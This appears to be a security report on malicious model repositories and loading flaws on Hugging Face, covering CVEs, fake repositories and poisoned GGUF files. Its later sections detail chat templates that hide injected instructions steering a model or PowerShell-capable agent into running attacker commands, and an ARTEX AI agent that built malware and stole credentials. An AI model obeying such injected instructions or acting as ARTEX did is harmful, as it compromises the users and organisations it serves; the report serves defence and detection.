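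Siddiq and colleagues then used several analysis tools to check the code itself, covering the 67,009 of 128,487 Python files that could run while a model loads. The tools found a lot of careless programming but no clear malware. For example, the malware-signature tool YARA flagged 7% of Hugging Face's custom-code repositories, but more than four fifths of its matches were for a signature that identifies a type of 3D graphics file.

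They also ran ClamAV and the model scanners Picklescan, ModelScan and ModelAudit on the repositories. None reported anything in the code that runs during loading. These tools mainly examine saved model files, so a clean result is little evidence that the Python files next to the weights are safe. As of October 2025, none of the five platforms isolated custom code while it ran. OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed every contribution to its 16 repositories by hand.

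The other platforms leave the decision to the developer, who may not know what the option does. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 discussions about it on programming sites and forums. Many developers thought turning it on only let the library read a model's descriptive data. Others confused it with choosing a particular version of the repository, or assumed it worked the same way in every library. People who post on such forums often have a problem to solve, so the sample can't show how common these mistakes are among all developers.

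Some developers avoided the option by copying a repository and editing its files, or by altering their local copy of the library. Others asked the library's maintainers to add the model's code to the official release. That would remove the need to trust the repository's code, but someone has to add the code for each new design.

### The Diffusers flaws

In 2026, security researchers found several ways for a repository to run code even when a developer leaves `trust_remote_code` off, which should keep the repository's Python files from running.

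One group of flaws was in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. The Hacker News (2026) cites more than 8.1 million downloads of the library in July 2026. A repository for Diffusers can include a custom pipeline, a Python file that connects the parts of the model. If `trust_remote_code` is off, the library should stop with an error and give the developer a link to the file, so they can read it before deciding whether to run it.

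Zaban and Shani explain in *FaceHugger* (2026) why this did not always happen. Their employer, the security company Zafran, published their findings on 27 July. Before version 0.38.0, Diffusers normally loaded a model from the hub like this.

1. It downloaded the configuration file.
2. It checked whether the repository contained a custom pipeline that the configuration or the developer had asked for. If so, and `trust_remote_code` was off, it stopped.
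3. It downloaded the remaining files.
4. It read the configuration again from the local copy, worked out which Python file to use and ran it.

The library did not check again in step 4, so any Python file that step 2 had missed and step 4 found would run without permission. Security researchers call this kind of weakness "time of check to time of use", because what a program uses may no longer be what it checked earlier.

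CVE-2026-45804 (severity 7.5) is the classic case of a configuration changing between check and use. The library contacted the hub once before checking the configuration and again before using it, and by default it asked for the newest version of the repository each time. If the publisher changed the configuration between the two requests, the library checked a harmless version and then used a different one.

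The gap lasted about 0.3 seconds in Zaban and Shani's tests, and it did not occur if the developer had already cached the files. An attacker could hardly hit a chosen victim this way. But someone who controlled a popular repository could briefly make the change, undo it, and repeat this until it coincided with a download. With a million fresh downloads a month, spread evenly, roughly one attempt in nine would affect someone.

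Exploiting CVE-2026-44827 (severity 8.8) did not depend on timing. If the developer did not name a custom pipeline, step 4 turned the missing name into the word "None" and looked for a file called `None.py`. Step 2 did not look for that file, so a repository containing it passed the check and its code ran. If the file also supplied a working pipeline, the developer would get the expected images and have no reason to look further.

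OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes three related cases that a GitHub user named Vancir reported. Together they are CVE-2026-44513, also rated 8.8. In one case, the developer took the model from one repository and the pipeline from another, and the library searched the wrong repository's list of files. In the other two, the developer loaded the model from a folder on their own machine. The check was part of the download routine, so the library skipped it and ran Python files in the folder, or a pipeline from the hub, without asking the developer.

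Local folders matter to organisations that download a model once and share it internally. Their developers could lose the protection because the files were already inside the network.

Zaban and Shani describe all these flaws as "time of check to time of use", but only CVE-2026-45804 depends on the repository changing. In the other cases the files can stay the same, and the checking code looks in a different place from the loading code. Scanners that read pickle files differently from how the model library reads them have much the same problem. Pinning the download to one version of the repository would have prevented the swap in CVE-2026-45804 but not the other attacks.

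On 19 March 2026, Zafran reported the two flaws it had found. Version 0.38.0 fixed all three CVEs. Zaban and Shani date its release to 30 April, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* gives 1 May. The developers moved the check from the download routine to the function that loads custom Python files. As OSV explains, all such files pass through this function, whether they come from a local folder, the hub or a mirror. The library now checks permission just before it would run the code, much as zero trust places access checks close to the resource they protect.

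Even a correctly placed check can't guarantee that the code that runs is the code the developer approved. Zaban and Shani found a related flaw in `transformers` that affects people who have turned on `trust_remote_code`. Some loading routes fetch the latest configuration and then separately request the latest version of the Python file. If the publisher changes the file between the two requests, the library prints a warning but runs the new code, though the developer may have reviewed only the old version. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the flaw.

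### The Transformers configuration flaw

SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports that Pluto Security disclosed a different flaw in `transformers`, CVE-2026-4372, on 4 June 2026. One extra field in a model's configuration file could make the library download and run a stranger's code, even with `trust_remote_code` off.

The `transformers` library copied almost every field in the configuration into an object in memory, without checking whether a publisher should be able to set it. One of these fields, `_attn_implementation_internal`, selects the code for attention, the calculation that relates the words of a text to one another. Since March 2025, the library has been able to download faster versions of this code for particular processors from the hub, as Python packages called kernels. If the field contained the name of a repository, the library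 downloaded the package from there and imported it, which ran the package's code.

The library's developers had meant the field for internal use only, but Pluto Security points out that `transformers` removed it when saving a configuration and not when reading one. The developers had also required `trust_remote_code` for running the model's own Python files but not for kernels, so the option controlled only one of the library's two ways to run code from the hub.

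The attack worked only on machines with an optional package, also called `kernels`. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions of `transformers` in the six months before the fix, but only about 1.7 million downloads of `kernels`. Neither figure is a count of people, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, but the smaller one is probably the better guide to how many machines were exposed. Pluto Security argues that the exposed machines were often valuable targets, because people install `kernels` on powerful servers that may also hold passwords and training data. The company proposed a severity score of 9.6, and Hugging Face lowered it to 7.8.

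The two accounts also differ on which versions were vulnerable. Pluto Security says the flaw first appeared in version 4.56.0, released in August 2025, while OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0. Upgrading to 5.3.0 or later fixes it.

Hugging Face released that version on 4 March 2026, ten days after Pluto Security's first report. The library now ignores two internal fields in a downloaded configuration. It also requires `trust_remote_code` for kernels from outside Hugging Face's official kernel collection. This permission check is the stronger protection, because it still works if an attacker finds another way to specify a kernel. The list of ignored fields blocks only the fields on it, and Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted fields.

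Users had little reason to upgrade quickly. The release notes mentioned a security fix in one item among routine changes, and the entry in the vulnerability catalogue did not appear until 24 May, 81 days later. Until then, an organisation that relies on published security alerts to decide what to upgrade would have had no warning. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

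Two further flaws in `transformers` became public in the following months. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) concerns LightGlue, a model that matches points between images, and has a severity of 7.7. A developer could turn `trust_remote_code` off, but a setting in the repository's configuration overrode that choice, in effect letting the publisher consent on the developer's behalf.

The other, CVE-2026-80047, is milder. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) reports that some versions of the library saved a repository's custom text-generation code to the user's cache before asking for permission. If the user refused, the library did not run the code but left the file in the cache, where a later load that the user had approved might use it. CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, knew of no fix when it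 published the note on 1 September 2026.

Zafran and Pluto Security demonstrated these attacks, and neither reported criminals using them. Leaving `trust_remote_code` off is still worthwhile because it blocks the simplest attack and most models don't need the option. But this protects users only if the library's developers have found every way a repository can supply code, and in 2026 they repeatedly turned out to have missed some. Pluto Security concludes that organisations should treat loading a model as running a program, whatever the settings, which seems reasonable given this record.

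### Dataset loading scripts

Hugging Face chose a stricter solution for datasets. Its `datasets` library used to run the Python loading scripts in some dataset repositories. Version 4.0, released in July 2025, removed that feature, and the library now stops with an error if a dataset depends on a script. Older versions can still run these scripts.

This was practical because fewer than 4% of datasets in the 2024 MalHug scan had a script, and publishers can often convert the records to ordinary tables instead. A model with a new design has no such simple substitute for its code until somebody adds that code to the library.

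Removing scripts from the library protects its users' machines. Hugging Face's own servers also process datasets, and Zaban and Shani recount that in July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of those servers.

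## The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter and the limits of trusting a name or a web address

The protections described so far take effect when a library loads a model. In May 2026 an attacker got around them by persuading people to run a repository's script themselves. The repository had the name of an OpenAI model and was on a website that many companies allow, but neither fact was good evidence that its files were safe.

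HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how the AI security company discovered an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter on 7 May. OpenAI had released the genuine model the month before. It finds and redacts personal information in ordinary text, according to The Hacker News (2026). The imitation reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending repositories before Hugging Face removed it.

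### How the attack worked

Someone who followed the instructions on the page would have gone through these steps.

1. The visitor read a model card that the attacker had copied almost word for word from OpenAI, including a link to OpenAI's own PDF about the model. The one notable change was in the instructions, which were to download the repository and run a script from it.
2. The script ran some decoy code that imitated the output of a model in training. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing website and ran it in a hidden window.
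3. The command downloaded a second script, which requested administrator rights. This script downloaded the final program, set Microsoft Defender (the antivirus software built into Windows) to ignore it, and started it.
4. The final program collected browser passwords and cookies, Discord account data, cryptocurrency wallets, files with server logins, and screenshots. It sent everything to a server that the attacker controlled.

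The page also had instructions for Linux and macOS, but on those systems the attack failed silently at step 2. That probably spared most servers that run models. However, developers' Windows computers, which often hold passwords for many other systems, were at risk.

HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the script to wipe the machine instead of trying to clean it, and to replace every password and key stored there. Stolen cookies are a particular problem because they can keep a user logged in, so a thief may not need the password or the second login step. An access system that also checks the device, as BeyondCorp does, is more likely to detect that the request comes from another device.

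### What a careful developer could have noticed

The table goes through the checks that a developer or a company might have made before and during the download.

| Check | What it would have shown | Warning sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | The genuine Hugging Face site | No |
| Account name | `Open-OSS`, which is not OpenAI's account | Yes, for someone who knew the right name |
| Model card | OpenAI's text, with a link to OpenAI's own document | No |
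| Popularity | First place on the trending list, about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes | No |
| Scan for malicious pickle files | Nothing about the script, which is not a pickle file | No |
| Instructions | Run a script, instead of loading the model through a library | Yes |
| The script's code | A supposed file-integrity check that contacted a disguised web address | Yes |
| Outgoing connections | A text-sharing site and two unfamiliar domains | Yes, if somebody was watching or blocking them |

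HiddenLayer calls the case typosquatting, which means registering a name so close to a well-known one that people confuse the two. Classic typosquatting relies on typing errors, but this attacker used the model's real name and an account name that sounded plausible because OpenAI calls some of its open models "gpt-oss". People who found the repository through the trending list never typed a name. The safest way to find the right account was to follow the link from OpenAI's website.

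The instructions were a stronger clue, but many legitimate repositories also come with Python files and unusual setup steps. Anyone who read past the decoy code in the script would have seen that it was malicious. The function that fetched the command was named as if it verified checksums, the fingerprints used to confirm that a file is intact, but it began by turning off the check that confirms a website's identity.

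The command itself was never in the repository. It was on the text-sharing site, where the attacker could change it at any time without changing the repository. A scan of the repository could therefore find at most a suspicious downloader, and pinning the download to one version would have kept the script the same but not the command it fetched.

A gateway that opens files on a disposable machine might have missed the final program too. Before doing anything harmful, the program checked for signs of virtual machines and analysis tools, such as an unusually small disk or screen.

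Limits on outgoing traffic would probably have worked best. A computer that could reach only Hugging Face and a few other approved addresses could not have fetched the command in step 2, and the attack would have ended there. Such egress control is a perimeter measure, so a perimeter can still be useful after a harmful file has crossed it.

### Downloads and likes as evidence

The repository collected its 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in less than 18 hours. Kellas and colleagues used a threshold of a thousand downloads a month to pick out popular repositories, and at that rate this one would have passed it in under five minutes. A company that accepted only popular models would therefore have accepted it.

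HiddenLayer considers both the 244,000 downloads and the 667 likes "almost certainly artificially inflated". The evidence is stronger for the likes. Of the 667 accounts that left one, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only ten fit neither pattern. HiddenLayer gives no similar breakdown of the downloads, but a download count measures requests, and a simple program can make thousands. Nobody has established how many people ran the script, and the number could be very small compared with the number of downloads.

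Fake likes and downloads can also lead to real downloads. If they help put a repository on the trending list, some people who browse the list will download it.

Some of the suspicious accounts followed an account called `anthfu`. On 24 April, thirteen days before the discovery, that account had uploaded six repositories whose names referred to well-known models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.6. They contained nearly the same script, which fetched its command from the same address. HiddenLayer also found that one of the attacker's domains had served malware connected to an earlier campaign on npm, the main public index of JavaScript packages. The company thinks the campaigns may be linked.

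Attackers have since faked popularity on a much larger scale. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign that JFrog investigated in late November 2026. The attackers created at least 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, pages that run demonstrations of AI models in a browser. These led visitors to at least 1,559 repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing program code, and from there to a fake download page. Visitors who followed the instructions on that page installed a password stealer instead of a cheat for the online game Roblox.

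The attackers' GitHub accounts gave one another's repositories about 340,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, or roughly 200 each. Account age was no better evidence of trustworthiness than stars. Most of the 175 Hugging Face accounts dated from the previous year, so a rule against new accounts would have missed them, even though the attackers created all the pages on a single day. Hugging Face disabled the pages after JFrog reported them, but JFrog found at least three waves of the campaign and thinks the attackers expected each to last only a couple of days.

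### Imitations of Qwen2

An attacker doesn't need a place on the trending list if the model's name is familiar enough. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, by the pseudonymous researcher halaali198, describes a model uploaded in March 2026 that was disguised as Alibaba's language model Qwen2 and opened a reverse shell. halaali198 found it on 30 March, three days after the upload, and reported it to Hugging Face and Amazon. Hugging Face then removed it.

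The connection went to a server in Amazon's Singapore data centres. Many companies use Amazon's cloud and allow connections to it, so the destination alone might not have looked suspicious. A strict firewall could still have blocked the connection because it used an unusual port number, which identifies a service on a server.

In October 2026 Pluto Security reported repositories imitating Qwen2 as well. It is unclear whether the same person was responsible.

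### Account names that change hands

Even a developer who checks the account name letter by letter can get a stranger's files, because the name may have a new owner. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) examined this problem for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. When a user or organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the name. Programs that load a model by that name then receive whatever the new owner has uploaded.

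If the original owner deletes the account and its models, programs that load those models stop working until a stranger registers the name, and somebody may investigate the error in the meantime. If the owner transfers the models to another account before deleting the old one, the programs keep working without interruption. Saraf and Balassiano illustrate this with an invented company called DentalAI, whose model finds cavities in dental images.

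1. Developers write the model's full name, `DentalAI/toothfAIry`, into their medical software.
2. Another company buys DentalAI and transfers the model to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the software continues to work.
3. The administrators delete the old DentalAI account. The redirect still works.
4. A stranger registers the name DentalAI and uploads a harmful model called `toothfAIry`. The redirect stops, and the software downloads the stranger's model.

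The redirect is convenient, but it may keep users from noticing that their software depends on a name nobody owns any more. An allowlist of approved publishers would not help, because the name on the list would still match.

Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both services have catalogues of models that customers can run in the cloud, and many of these models come from Hugging Face. The researchers searched each catalogue for models whose Hugging Face accounts no longer existed, and found several in both.

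They then registered one of the abandoned Hugging Face names in Google's catalogue and uploaded a model under the original model's name. When they deployed it through Vertex AI, it opened a reverse shell to their server, giving them control of an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The same method worked on Azure, where they obtained the permissions of the service that ran the model. They describe this as a first foothold in a customer's systems. They removed the harmful code from both models afterwards.

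Google's catalogue showed a green tick beside models it had verified, meaning it had confirmed that they would run on Vertex AI. Customers could easily have taken the tick as a judgement about safety or the publisher, and models with abandoned names still had it.

Kaggle, Google's data science site, also listed several models with names that a stranger could register. Saraf and Balassiano found thousands of GitHub projects, some of them popular, that referred to such names in working code, documentation and example notebooks. They report no criminal use of the method, so these numbers count exposed projects, not attacked ones.

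Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now checks its catalogue every day for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist. It marks them "verification unsuccessful", and customers can no longer deploy them. A stranger who registered a deleted name before the next check might still go undetected, because the account would exist again by then.

Saraf and Balassiano also discussed the problem with Microsoft and Hugging Face, but report no comparable change at either company. In September 2025 they wrote that the risk remained. A permanent ban on reusing deleted names would prevent this attack, but people could no longer reclaim names they had given up.

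Users can protect themselves by pinning a model to one commit, a saved version of the repository with its own identifier. Hugging Face repositories use Git, a version-control system that calculates this identifier from the repository's contents and history. A stranger's repository with different files would not contain the approved commit, so the download would fail. Saraf and Balassiano also suggest keeping a checked copy on the organisation's own storage and searching code for references to abandoned names.

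Pinning protects developers only if they choose the right repository. A developer who pinned the fake Privacy Filter on its first day would have received the same malicious script every time.

A folder name can cause similar confusion. A developer who asks `transformers` to load something like `checkpoints/some-model` may mean a folder on their own computer, but repository names on the hub have the same form. If the folder is missing, the library can look for the repository instead, and a stranger may have registered the account `checkpoints`. Checkmarx, another software security company, studied this problem, registered several such names to keep them from attackers, and reported them to Hugging Face. Developers can avoid the problem with a setting that restricts the library to local files.

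### Malware on an allowed address

When a company puts Hugging Face on its allowlist so that developers can download models, attackers can use the site as ordinary file storage, and their victims don't need to be interested in machine learning.

Bitdefender, a Romanian antivirus company, reported such a case in January 2026. Criminals had stored Android malware in a Hugging Face repository, where they rebuilt it about every 15 minutes and made more than 6,000 commits. Each build had a different fingerprint, so a scanner that compares fingerprints would need an update for each one. A scanner that recognises the program's behaviour, or code that all the builds share, would do better.

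A few months later, attackers also used the hub to receive stolen data. VPNCentral's *Malicious npm package abused Hugging Face* summarises JFrog's 23 April 2026 analysis of a JavaScript package called `js-logger-pack`. When a developer installed the package, a hidden step downloaded malware for their operating system from a Hugging Face repository. The malware recorded what the developer typed and uploaded it to datasets on Hugging Face.

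Both the download and the upload went to an approved site. A company could reduce the risk by allowing the hub only on machines that need it. A JavaScript developer, for example, may never have to download a model. This would not protect the machine-learning team, whose computers need the connection.

### The ARTEX campaign

On 24 November 2026 an attacker used a false model name and stole data through the hub. JFrog concluded with high confidence that the work was done by an AI agent, a system in which a language model plans a task and uses other software to carry it out. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes JFrog's findings in detail.

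The agent was part of ARTEX, an open-source platform for automated hacking. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports an FBI alert of 13 November, which said criminals had used ARTEX since at least August. The FBI warned that people with little technical skill could use it to attack several organisations at once, and that some intrusions had taken under three hours from target selection to privileged access. The original developer made the code unavailable on GitHub on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version were still circulating.

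The first model was named `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, as if it were a version of Meta's Llama. It contained no real model. The attacker had included three ways to run code: Python files in the repository, pickle files and the chat template. The Python files would run only if the user turned on `trust_remote_code`. PyTorch's weights-only mode blocks the pickle files. `transformers` blocks the template attack, but some other programs that run models do not restrict templates in this way.

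Any of the three would have collected passwords and keys from the settings of running programs and details of the machine, and looked for an access token for Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many servers. An intruder with such a token may be able to reach other machines inside the network.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine, apparently as a test. It copied the machine's secrets, including the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list, to a Hugging Face repository. The leak allowed JFrog to identify ARTEX and the language model behind it, GPT-5.4. The person directing the agent remains unknown.

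The account then uploaded nine malformed repositories, which JFrog interpreted as experiments with how libraries load tokenizers. Five hours after the first model, it published another, `mistral-7b-utterance`, under a new account name. This model had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Its code searched for folders and database settings that seemed to belong to a particular platform for running models.

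Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the code had reached a real victim. The campaign still shows how quickly an attacker can now replace a failed attempt, since the second model took an afternoon and was better suited to avoiding scanners.

Other ARTEX users have had more success at stealing credentials. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon found a large operation that used stolen keys for AI services to run the language models that searched for more keys. In *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates*, Ofonagoro (2026) relays a warning from the security company Check Point that criminals also use the agents to steal developers' software-signing certificates. Such thefts could undermine any defence that relies on signatures to prove who published a file.

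The hardest part of the fake Llama attack for a perimeter to stop is how the model returned stolen data. Its code contained a write token, a password-like key that let it upload files to the attacker's repository through Hugging Face's normal service. An allowlist would have blocked the Privacy Filter malware's connections to a text-sharing site and two unfamiliar domains. The fake Llama model could make all its connections to Hugging Face, so the same allowlist would have let the data out.

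ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers that load models download from Hugging Face but not upload to it. A company can enforce this at a proxy, an intermediate server that handles its web traffic, if the proxy decrypts the traffic and can tell downloads from uploads. Staff who publish models would need an exception, preferably on a separate machine. ThreatRoundup's suggested rule covers only uploads to model repositories. The malware in `js-logger-pack` uploaded stolen data to datasets, so a company would have to block those uploads too.

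## The November 2026 scan of 3.27 million model repositories

Hugging Face received other malicious uploads in the same week as the fake Llama model of 24 November. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the hub. Düzgün, a security researcher, ran the scan on 26 November for a project called Malspark and found five malicious repositories from two accounts. By the next day, the five repositories had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times.

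All five contained models in GGUF, a format for running language models on one's own computer. None ran code when a program loaded the model, so a restricted loader would have had nothing to block. The attackers used the chat template, which formats a conversation before the model reads it, to get a person or an AI agent to run a command.

### What the scan examined

*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 repositories, about 7% of the total, had GGUF files. They held 2.56 petabytes of weights. Reading all of that in one day would require a connection of about 30 gigabytes per second, but looking for this kind of attack requires reading much less data. A GGUF file has its chat template and list of contents near the front, and a scanner can calculate from the list how long the file should be.

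ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that Düzgün analysed the text of 572,184 chat templates without running them. There were more than twice as many templates as GGUF repositories, presumably because many repositories hold several files, and because models in other formats also have templates.

The scan covered only public model repositories, not private ones, datasets or Spaces. Checking templates and file lengths can't show what a model learned in training, so the other 3.27 million repositories may still contain harmful material that these checks don't look for.

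### Where a GGUF file can hide content

People run GGUF models with programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF*, a guide to the format, points out that GGUF's main convenience is keeping everything in one file, while a safetensors repository usually has several. The file is laid out in this order.

1. A header and a table of metadata, which includes the chat template.
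2. A table of the tensors, with the position of each.
3. Some padding, and then the weights themselves.

llama.cpp and LM Studio read only the positions listed in the table when they load the file. An attacker can therefore append a complete Windows program after the last tensor, and the model will work as before, without any warning. The appended program does nothing until something else extracts it from the file and starts it.

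This trick doesn't work with safetensors. Its loader rejects a file unless the listed tensors fill it exactly, so even a few extra bytes cause an error. GGUF programs could probably apply a similar rule, since the file contains the information they need.

The template is a small program written in the Jinja2 language. Software such as llama.cpp runs it in a restricted engine that has no access to Python or the operating system. The attackers did not need to break out of that engine, because templates exist to add text to the model's input, and these added instructions that never appeared in the chat window. A scanner that looks for templates trying to run system commands would have missed them.

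Models in safetensors and PyTorch formats have the same kind of template, usually in a separate file. A company that accepted only safetensors would have kept out the appended program, but an attacker could still have given its models hidden instructions.

Pillar Security (2025), an AI security company, described poisoned GGUF templates in July 2025. It warned that a repository's page could show a clean template while the file people downloaded contained a malicious one. It had reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio in June. According to Pillar, the two companies did not consider this a vulnerability in their platforms and left it to users to vet the models.

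Düzgün also cites a 2026 laboratory study in which Fogel and colleagues tested the method on 18 models and four programs for running them. Some of the templates stayed dormant until a certain phrase appeared, and others took over an agent's use of other software. As far as Düzgün knows, the November repositories are the first reported case of criminals combining a malicious template with a program at the end of the same file.

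### A hidden program and a later trigger

An account called `Mir2k` published two of the five models. Both were advertised as "uncensored" or "abliterated", terms for models altered to refuse fewer requests. Original developers rarely release such versions, so users are accustomed to getting them from strangers.

Reports give different dates for these models because they refer to different events. According to ThreatRoundup, the account's repositories were created on 22 November. Both Faisal and Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, report that the files were uploaded on 22 and 24 November. The templates were clean until `Mir2k` replaced them on 26 November, the day of the scan.

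| Date (November 2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 and 22 | A second account, `timdedid`, uploads three copies of another model |
| 22 | `Mir2k` creates 14 repositories and uploads its first model |
| 24 | `Mir2k` uploads its second model |
| 26 | `Mir2k` replaces both templates twice, about nine hours apart; Düzgün scans the hub |
| 27 | Düzgün publishes the findings, with all five repositories still online |
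| 28 | Faisal reports that Hugging Face has disabled them |

The other twelve `Mir2k` repositories were empty, so they would pass any scan. They were named after models that people expected but did not exist yet, such as `Qwen4-27B`. The attacker may have planned to fill the repositories when the real models came out and people began searching for them.

After the change of 26 November, the attack on a user went as follows.

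1. The user asked the model a question, and the template added a hidden message in French. It told the model to begin every answer with a particular command for PowerShell, the Windows command-line tool.
2. The model printed the command at the top of an otherwise normal answer.
3. If the user copied the command into PowerShell and ran it, the command found the model file on the disk, extracted the hidden program and started it.

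The program, called "ollie", is a remote access trojan, which lets an intruder control the computer from elsewhere. It can steal browser passwords, though Cornelißen notes that it can't read those protected by a newer form of encryption in Chrome. It can also record what the user types and take pictures through the webcam. It targets two cryptocurrency wallets and mines the cryptocurrency Monero when the computer is idle. A scheduled task restarts it every ten minutes, and stopping its process crashes Windows.

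Step 3 did not require a download, because the program had already crossed the perimeter with the model, possibly days earlier, in a file that a gateway would have treated as data. Limits on outgoing traffic would have stopped the fake Privacy Filter before its malware arrived, but they could not have prevented this program from starting. They might still have prevented it from reaching its operator, because it used Tor, an anonymity network that companies can often block.

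Antivirus engines and pickle scanners did not flag the files. In one file, the attacker had compressed the program, removing the patterns that scanners recognise. According to Hugging Face's documentation, which Cornelißen cites, the site's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB. One of the two models has about nine billion weights, which alone take up about 4.5 GB at half a byte per weight, a common level of compression, so the virus scan probably skipped that file. Comparing each file's length with its table of tensors would have revealed the extra data in both, whatever the data looked like.

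### Instructions addressed to an AI agent

The account `timdedid` published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model under different names and promoted them to people who work in security. Their template checked the user's latest message for a trigger phrase as ordinary as "What is", but the files contained no hidden program.

When the phrase appeared, the template added a paragraph disguised as a system instruction, directed at any agent with PowerShell access, to download a script from a website and run it in a hidden window. According to ThreatRoundup, the website was an ordinary one that had been hacked. A blocklist of known malicious addresses therefore might not have included it, but an allowlist of approved addresses would have stopped the download.

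Someone who only chatted with the model was in little danger, since the model could not run anything by itself. The attack worked on an agent only if the model followed the false instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. A model with just 1.7 billion weights may often fail to follow such an instruction correctly. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody has reported what it would have done.

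In the `Mir2k` attack, a person had to see a strange command and decide to run it. An agent that runs commands without asking removes that last check, and the command comes from an internal machine under a legitimate user's account. An agent that asks for approval each time would at least show the user the download before it happens.

### Why a check at download misses a later change

A company that downloaded the first `Mir2k` model on 23 November and inspected its template might have approved the model, because the template was harmless. If the company's developers kept loading the model by name without specifying a version, they could have received the malicious template three days later.

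This is the fourth assumption of perimeter defence, that what somebody approved has not changed since. A scan of the whole hub has the same weakness. If Düzgün had run the scan on 25 November and checked only templates, it could have found at most the three `timdedid` repositories.

Pinning the model to one commit would have kept the new template out. Cornelißen recommends also recording the file's fingerprint and repeating the checks on every new version. The template is inside the GGUF file, so `Mir2k` could not replace it without changing the fingerprint.

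But the version the company pinned on 23 November would already have contained the trojan. A matching fingerprint shows only that a file has not changed since someone recorded its fingerprint. The trojan would have been dormant on the company's machines, and the right command from any source could have started it.

Checking the file's length would have worked from the first day, since the appended program was already there. For the templates, ThreatRoundup suggests that teams supply one they have reviewed and set the software to use it instead of the one in the file. This also protects against later changes, but someone has to find a suitable template for each model.

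Düzgün has released gguf-radar, a tool that performs both checks without running the model. It can also rebuild a GGUF file without the hidden content, leaving the weights unchanged. Cornelißen had not tested the tool and advises reading its code first and running it in isolation, because it had been public for only two days.

### Downloads, victims and remaining copies

Düzgün refers to more than 2,400 victims in the report's title but explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. ThreatRoundup breaks the total down into 1,488 and 458 downloads for the two `Mir2k` models and 482 for the three `timdedid` models. Anyone who downloaded a `Mir2k` model before 26 November got the trojan without the template that triggered it. Nobody knows how many people ran the command afterwards.

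Düzgün treats the number of downloads as an upper limit on the number of people affected. That is probably right for individuals, who may download the same model more than once, but it could be wrong for a company, where one download to an internal mirror may supply the whole staff.

The count also kept rising after the report came out, and Faisal gives a later total of 2,807. Researchers who wanted to examine the files may have made some of the 379 additional downloads.

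Hugging Face disabled the repositories, but this did not remove copies elsewhere. On 29 November Cornelißen found one of the `timdedid` models still available from Ollama's public library, with 173 downloads. The fingerprint in Ollama's records matched the one Düzgün had published for the malicious file, which also gives the original report some independent support.

Companies can search their own machines for the published fingerprints. The search has to include caches, servers and internal mirrors. It will find the files even if somebody has renamed them, but it will miss modified copies, whose fingerprints differ. If a user compresses one of these models further or trains it on new data, and publishes the result, the malicious template could survive in a model whose fingerprint isn't on any list.

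### False alarms at the scale of the hub

Five malicious repositories among 3,273,389 is about one in 655,000. With so few real cases, even a very accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. A scanner that detected all five and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others would raise about 3,270 false alarms, and only about 0.15% of its alarms would be real. At ten minutes per alarm, one person would need about 14 working weeks to investigate them all.

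Either a lower error rate or a narrower search would improve on this. The table shows the effect of both, again assuming that the scanner finds all five.

| What the scanner checks | Wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,273,389 repositories | 0.1% | about 3,270 | 0.15% |
| All 3,273,389 repositories | 0.01% | about 327 | 1.5% |
| The 226,310 GGUF repositories | 0.1% | about 226 | 2.2% |
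| The 226,310 GGUF repositories | 0.01% | about 23 | 18% |

For half of the alarms in a scan of the whole hub to be real, the scanner could raise only five false alarms across 3.27 million repositories. The file check can come closer to this than the template check, because software can calculate whether a file is longer than the length given in its table, and few legitimate files are likely to end with a Windows program. Deciding whether a template's instructions are malicious takes judgement, because many legitimate templates also contain conditions and add text that users don't see. Reviewers can save some work by grouping identical templates, since models derived from the same original often share one.

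The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of the more than four million models it examined. About 1.3% of the models had such issues, more than 8,000 times the rate in Düzgün's scan.

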